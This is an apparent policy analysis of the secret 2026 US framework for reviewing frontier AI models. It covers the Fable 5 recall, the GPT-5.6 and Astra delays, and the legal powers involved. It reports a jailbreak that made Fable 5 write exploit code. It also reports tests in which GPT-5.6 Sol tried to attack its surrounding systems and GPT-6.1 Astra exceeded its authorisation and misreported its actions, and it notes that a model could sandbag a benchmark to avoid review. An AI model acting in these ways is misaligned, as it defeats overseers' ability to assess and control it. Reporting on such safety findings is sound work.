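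The government relied on three exemptions in the freedom of information law to withhold the framework. The first protects national security secrets, and the government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The second rests on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats. The third covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal discussion before a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had told the Daily Signal in August that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". His argument is strong against the exemption for internal discussion because officials had finished the document, but weaker against the national security claim because judges tend to defer to the government on such claims. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the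 exemptions claimed.

No news of publication had appeared by early December. The group had asked for the version completed by August 1, so the index, which lists only the July 31 version, doesn't show whether officials have changed the text since then. In the autumn, the White House and leading companies published a different voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward self-regulation. The public can therefore read what companies have promised, but not the government's procedure for reviewing their models.

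### Should the rules be secret?

The most practical complaint is that some companies know the rules and others don't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. People in the industry worry, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), that a company that hasn't seen the terms can't plan a launch around them and may not volunteer. The harm is limited for now because companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. It is greatest for a company about to catch up with the leaders, which needs to know months ahead how to store a model, whom to call and how much time to allow. Smaller developers also told Nolan they feared customers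 would come to prefer "government-approved" models.

The public can't check the government's work either. In ARI's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares this to banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. If the NSA found that a dangerous model was not covered, or delayed a harmless one, outsiders would have no standard on which to base an objection. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It imagines an administration that secretly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present arrangements outsiders probably wouldn't notice if it did. In August, U.S. senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy.

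The administration has given few reasons for its secrecy. When Axios asked in early August, a White House official answered that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This suggests the framework was not classified then, which is hard to reconcile with the national security claim of October. According to the Daily Signal, defenders of the decision have also pointed out that the framework will change as the technology does. That is a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies routinely revise published guidance.

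The case for classifying the benchmark is much stronger. A developer that had the test tasks could train its model on them, and the score would mean little. A developer that knew the exact threshold could avoid review by aiming just below it or by training the model to do badly on purpose. The tasks themselves may also be sensitive. If the NSA bases them on unpatched software flaws or on its own methods of attack, publishing them would help the people the review is meant to stop.

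Even here, secrecy has a drawback, because outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good. If the NSA gives each model only a few attempts, luck could determine whether a model near the threshold scores above or below it. The government could reduce this problem without revealing any tasks by publishing what kinds of skill it tests, how many attempts each model gets and how it treats borderline scores. UK AISI already publishes details of this kind about its simulated networks, and they do little to help a developer cheat.

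Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction is about right. By that standard, the steps, deadlines, security terms and criteria for choosing partners should be public. Whether to name the partners is harder to decide, because customer lists are commercially sensitive and a published list would show attackers which organisations to target if they want to steal an unreleased model.

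## Which launches have been delayed or restricted, and how?

The framework's text is secret, so the best public evidence of how review works is what happened to particular models. Between April and November 2026, the US government forced two models offline and asked OpenAI to launch the GPT-5.6 family to a few customers first. Anthropic and OpenAI also held models back voluntarily, sometimes for longer than the government did.

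### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, it decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could open up models of this class, and that it planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not one of the chosen partners, found the risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

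On April 17 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House. The administration was then seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). On April 29 an administration official confirmed that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies and organisations to the 50 or so that already had the model, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

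Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The NSA was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company responded, "Compute is not a constraint," and added that it was talking with the government about bringing in more parties.

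The objection about computing power has little to do with safety. It reflects a large customer's reluctance to share that power. The fear of misuse is more serious, because each new partner is another place where someone could steal or abuse access. But any organisation left out has to defend its software without the tool.

None of these accounts mentions a legal order behind the objection, so Anthropic could presumably have gone ahead. It kept talking to officials and later expanded the programme. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

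In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating early access. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, they meant the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. If the sources are right, the administration had gone from objecting informally to holding something close to a veto in under three months.

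### The Fable order

Anthropic first made a model in this class generally available on June 9, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos, in recent testing, took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, which gives an idea of what the safeguards had to contain. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal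 jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Events then moved quickly:

- June 9: Anthropic released both models.
- June 12, 5:21 p.m. in Washington: Anthropic received the order against access by foreign nationals and switched both models off for everyone that night.
- June 26: The government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to a selected group of US organisations.
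- June 30: The government lifted the controls on both models.
- July 1: Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

Anthropic blocked Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A ban on users abroad would have been easier to follow, since a company can estimate where a user is. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

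#### How serious was the failure?

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. As Anthropic later reconstructed it, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed that it mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model. If that is right, the order only denied foreigners capabilities they could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

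Anthropic is not a neutral judge, though, and its account changed slightly. On June 12 it mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until June 30. Officials could also reasonably have asked what else would get past the safeguards if this prompt did, and the comparison with other models doesn't answer that.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests and outputs. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 as minor.

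This is fairly convincing on the facts that Anthropic gives. The government has offered much less in reply. In his public remarks, at least, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked about cooperation and American leadership but did not explain why the bypass justified a recall.

#### What brought the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", even though the failure of the old ones had led CAISI's parent department to order the recall.

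The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that significantly advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and to send technical staff to work beside those testing it. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

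- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

Such a scale would have been useful on June 12, because both sides would at least have been arguing about a number they understood. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same work.

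Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither he nor Anthropic listed the conditions for approval, so it is hard to know how much the classifier, the tests and the promises each contributed. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it went to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had the model as about its safeguards.

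#### Was Anthropic a special target?

Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military use, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers therefore saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

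Later that month, officials also restricted an OpenAI model with similar abilities, which suggests that punishment was not the whole explanation. But they treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch. One possible reason is that Anthropic had turned down the requests it received. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

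### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June.

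Altman told his staff about the plan in a question-and-answer session on June 24, The Information reported. He also spoke that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two days later, OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. The company had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

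OpenAI described the government's role differently to its staff and to the public. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman's account to staff is probably the accurate one. It matches what Axios heard and fits the government's withheld emails about cleared partners, which begin on June 25.

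In the same announcement, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Sol did not reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI wrote that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and it gave this uncertainty as one of its own reasons for a phased release.

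The limits also covered Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the family. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, so holding Terra back probably did little for security.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch on July 9, just under two weeks after the preview began and about when Altman had hoped. A White House official rejected the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

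A week earlier Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5, which was accurate because a legal order was blocking its release. No order applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could have launched it to everyone on June 26. But the government had just taken a competitor's newest models off the market, and an executive in OpenAI's position would probably agree to wait two weeks.

### Delays the companies chose

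#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August because of its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy that requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The policy's highest level for hacking is Critical. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

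When the news broke on August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra was. In one test, the model built a chain of exploits that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

After the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI restarted the largest of them on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. The delay affected an earlier stage of development than any the government had asked to delay.

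OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, after judging that the safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

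The developer ran these tests itself, and Astra may have detected that it was being tested. Still, the US government has never given the public this much information about why a restriction ended.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

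Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two tests: whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and whether it reported its actions properly.

Beaumont's story for the Associated Press reports that OpenAI delayed the release, while The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI cancelled it. The difference may be small in practice, because a company can fix a model's problems and release the result under another version number.

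OpenAI gave up a product launch that was weeks away and admitted that a newer model behaved worse than an older one, which companies don't usually volunteer. Those concessions suggest that the decision was more than publicity, although the announcement came a day before AI executives met Trump in Washington, when it was convenient to show restraint. OpenAI's researchers were worried by what GPT-6.1 Astra did without permission. The US framework is badly designed to find that kind of problem, because a test of hacking ability measures only what a model can do.

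#### Anthropic's next models

On November 30, Amodei announced the longest planned delay. Anthropic postponed from November to January the pretraining of its next generation of models, which is the first and largest stage of training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the next model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No accident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

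Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the latest model's release rather than to training. A training delay is more likely, because in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei discusses paused releases separately and gives no number of weeks for them. Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models generally until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, which delayed some launches. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

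Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research meant to improve future ones. The wait is meant to keep a model with undetected faults from helping to build its successor and passing the faults on. Two weeks is short for finding subtle problems, and Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait may become longer.

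These measures come early enough to affect training and internal use, but they depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, which should make bad results harder to ignore, but it still decides when to resume training. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap is also a reason to doubt how long one company will keep waiting if the others don't. In the same essay, he asked Congress for rules that would slow everyone.

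### The cases side by side

| Model | Who restricted it | Instrument | Length | What release depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic; the White House opposed adding partners | Company decision; private objection | 63 days until Fable 5, a general-release model of the same class | Safeguards that Anthropic considered strong enough |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export control directive | 18 days; 14 for some users of Mythos 5 | No published condition; a new classifier, CAISI tests and promises came first |
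| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | Request to OpenAI | 13 days of limited preview | No published condition; more CAISI tests and meetings came first |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Company safety policy | 27 days from the news of the slowdown to the first release | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient for a Critical model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Company decision | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's standard for unauthorised behaviour |
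| Anthropic's next generation | Anthropic | Company decision | At least six weeks before training starts | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress |

The lengths are not strictly comparable because Fable 5's users lost access they already had, while nobody knows exactly when OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.6 or Astra if it had felt free to.

In the cases that ended in a release, the safeguards or the list of users changed, or officials learned more about the model. None of these developers is known to have made its model less capable to get it released. This makes the quality of safeguard testing very important.

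No one published a pass mark beforehand, either. OpenAI came closest, with a written definition of the Critical level that outsiders could compare with Astra's test results. But the definition only determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether Astra's were strong enough. In the two cases where the government imposed or requested the limits, officials have never explained what they needed to see.

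## Is the US review voluntary, and what legal power stands behind it?

Review is legally voluntary, because no federal statute requires a developer to show the government a model before releasing it and no published rule punishes a developer that declines. In practice, a company's freedom to decline depends on whether officials think its model is dangerous. If they do, the company has to consider what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

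### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the review still amounts to licensing. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system and points instead to the sequence of events. The June 2026 order disclaimed licensing, the Fable order followed ten days later, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 to a few chosen companies. Altman's public post about the decision began "Bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In the think tank's view, the Fable order is now "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

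*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, likewise describes the review as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The June order is the weakest part of the case. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without one. So the disclaimer gave up a power that the president probably didn't have. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the same section lays the groundwork for a compulsory scheme, especially by creating a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. But voluntary review needs a benchmark too.

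The Fable order is much stronger evidence because it followed a refusal. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts David Sacks's version, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

Anthropic had not refused review. It took part in the testing, launched its models and lost them three days later in a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. In one respect this is worse for a company than licensing, because a licence holder can rely on its permission unless the authorities revoke it under known rules.

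OpenAI's consent to a staged release is harder to interpret. The government requested the staged release but did not order it, and OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased launch. Fear of an order like the one Anthropic received probably also influenced the decision, though outsiders can't tell how much.

Other models stayed on sale or were released. GPT-5.5 remained available even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models. Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI when the White House publicly pressed it to sign one, and there is no report of a penalty. Since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July, the government has not publicly restricted another launch. Under a true licensing system, all of these models would have needed permission. The evidence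 that review is voluntary would be stronger if a leading company had refused a request since June and launched anyway, but there is no public case of that.

Companies also have reasons besides fear to cooperate. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government helps choose the trusted partners, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage, and that only officials can tell a developer whether its model is covered. Just Security adds that the leading companies gain influence by partnering with the White House and can use it to protect their position. Reddy also says a developer might decline and bet that the government won't escalate, but thinks this is unlikely after Anthropic's experience.

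Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ji says the review is voluntary in name, but companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. That description is about right. The framework itself gives officials no way to force companies to comply, so they have to rely on other powers.

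### Is-informed letters

The Fable order was an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through regulations. Agencies normally publish a draft of a new rule and take comments, but BIS can skip that step when it sends a letter. The company has to obey at once.

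Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters usually concern specific customers, often in China, and a broader public rule often follows. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The letter to Anthropic was also unusually broad, because it covered everyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

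Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter's legal citations fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also applied to Canadians and Germans, and it didn't explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 made possible. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems closer to officials' concerns.

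#### Is using a model an export?

The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable 5's weights (its parameters) would probably qualify, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

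An ordinary user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets back an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

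Commerce could answer that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but BIS still doesn't count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. If that risk isn't enough to make sharing a program a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should be enough for access to a model.

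Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. But this argument supports a ban on only those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

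Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's defence of the order, argues that officials who fear a leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reasonable way to run export controls, but it assumes that access to a model counts as an export. Commerce kept that assumption when it eased the order. Its new letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations and their foreign employees and expressly mentioned deemed exports.

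#### The limits of the power

Even if Commerce is right about the law, an export control can restrict only foreigners' access. The order led to a worldwide recall because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship or residence could have kept serving most Americans, so the same order would give the government much less power over it.

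Open-weight models are even harder to control this way, because the regulations exempt software that its makers have widely disseminated. The Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly use this exemption, but the exemption seems to fit parameters that anyone can download better than a model on private servers.

Commerce could instead add models to its public list of controlled items. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have put some model weights on the list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, partly because it said the rule stifled innovation. A year later, officials wanted to control a model quickly, but the list had no entry that covered it.

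### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict many dealings with foreigners, not only exports. The Treasury has already used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia, so remote access to a model would be less of an obstacle to using this law.

Other obstacles are larger. Congress barred the use of this law against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's written answers. The existing emergency declaration on information technology, *Executive Order 13873*, mainly covers imports from foreign adversaries, so a president would probably need a new one. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. According to the Harvard essay, this route is shakier than export control, and there is no public sign that the government has used it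 to restrict a model.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence, and to collect information from industry. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. The act is poorly suited to stopping a launch because Congress wrote it mainly to get things made and delivered. No president has publicly used it to hold a model back. An administration might try to demand early access to a model under the act, but that would stretch the law.

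### Exclusion from government contracts

The government can also stop buying from a company and make its contractors do the same. The company can still release a model to everyone else, but it can lose a lot of business. Anthropic faced this months before the review framework existed.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that on February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

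Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic challenged the designation under a 2018 procurement law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the designation under a separate military supply-chain law in a California district court.

Anthropic won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which provisionally blocked the designation on March 26. In August the court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that officials had also barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the government's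 supporting record "slim".

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. It refused to pause the other designation on April 8 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and upheld it 2–1 on September 25 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within his authority (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

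Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, though they reach opposite conclusions about much the same conduct. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

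Anthropic has some outside support. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's petition for rehearing was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

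Nobody has used this power against a company for declining a pre-release review. But Hegseth publicly connected the two disputes in June, when he welcomed the Fable order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. If the September ruling stands, developers that sell to the government will have one more reason to agree to officials' requests.

### What would a real licensing system need?

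A president can ask companies to submit their models, but a general ban on releasing frontier models without permission would need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach this conclusion partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Control over the launch of the country's most advanced AI models would very likely be such a matter. Commerce could also face a challenge under the same doctrine if it tried to turn is-informed letters into a routine approval system, because Congress passed the 2018 act to control exports.

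#### Are models speech?

Free speech protections might limit even what Congress can authorise. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. In the closest precedent, Bernstein needed a licence under arms export law to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and argued that this violated his freedom of speech. A district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that communicates with people from object code, which only instructs a machine.

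Parameters look more like object code, since nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. But the case is not binding precedent and never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. A model's answers are easier to defend as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, so users could have a stronger free-speech claim than the developer.

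If releasing a model does count as speech, requiring a licence would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government would stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional and allow one only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They more readily accept licensing procedures that limit officials' discretion, set short deadlines and give applicants a quick route to a judge. Mark and Scher think courts could uphold an approval system for models on that basis.

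The 2026 arrangements would do badly by this standard. The framework is secret, the June order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's concern. Making review compulsory in its present form would expose the government to a lawsuit.

#### How much can courts review?

Export controls are harder to challenge than most government decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to ask a court to overturn an unreasonable agency decision. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. It is much less likely to win by arguing that they misjudged the evidence, which was Anthropic's main complaint about the Fable order.

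### The lawsuit over the Fable order

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion had a contract for Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export act and the emergency powers law, and that Fable 5 counts as informational material.

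A court can still hear claims of this kind. But the government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and judges rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force. No ruling had appeared by early December.

Several critics want Congress to settle the matter. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that lawmakers should clarify who may shut down a model, and Rozenshtein asks for meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Until Congress acts or a court rules, Commerce can send another letter on the same legal theory, and the company will have to obey long before a judge decides whether the theory is right.

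## What has Congress done, and what would the bills before it change?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on when the government may test an AI model or block its release. Members had questioned the administration about its secret review and produced at least six proposals. The most detailed would give the Commerce Department explicit power to stop a model and restrict the kind of improvised order that took Fable 5 offline.

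### What can Congress find out?

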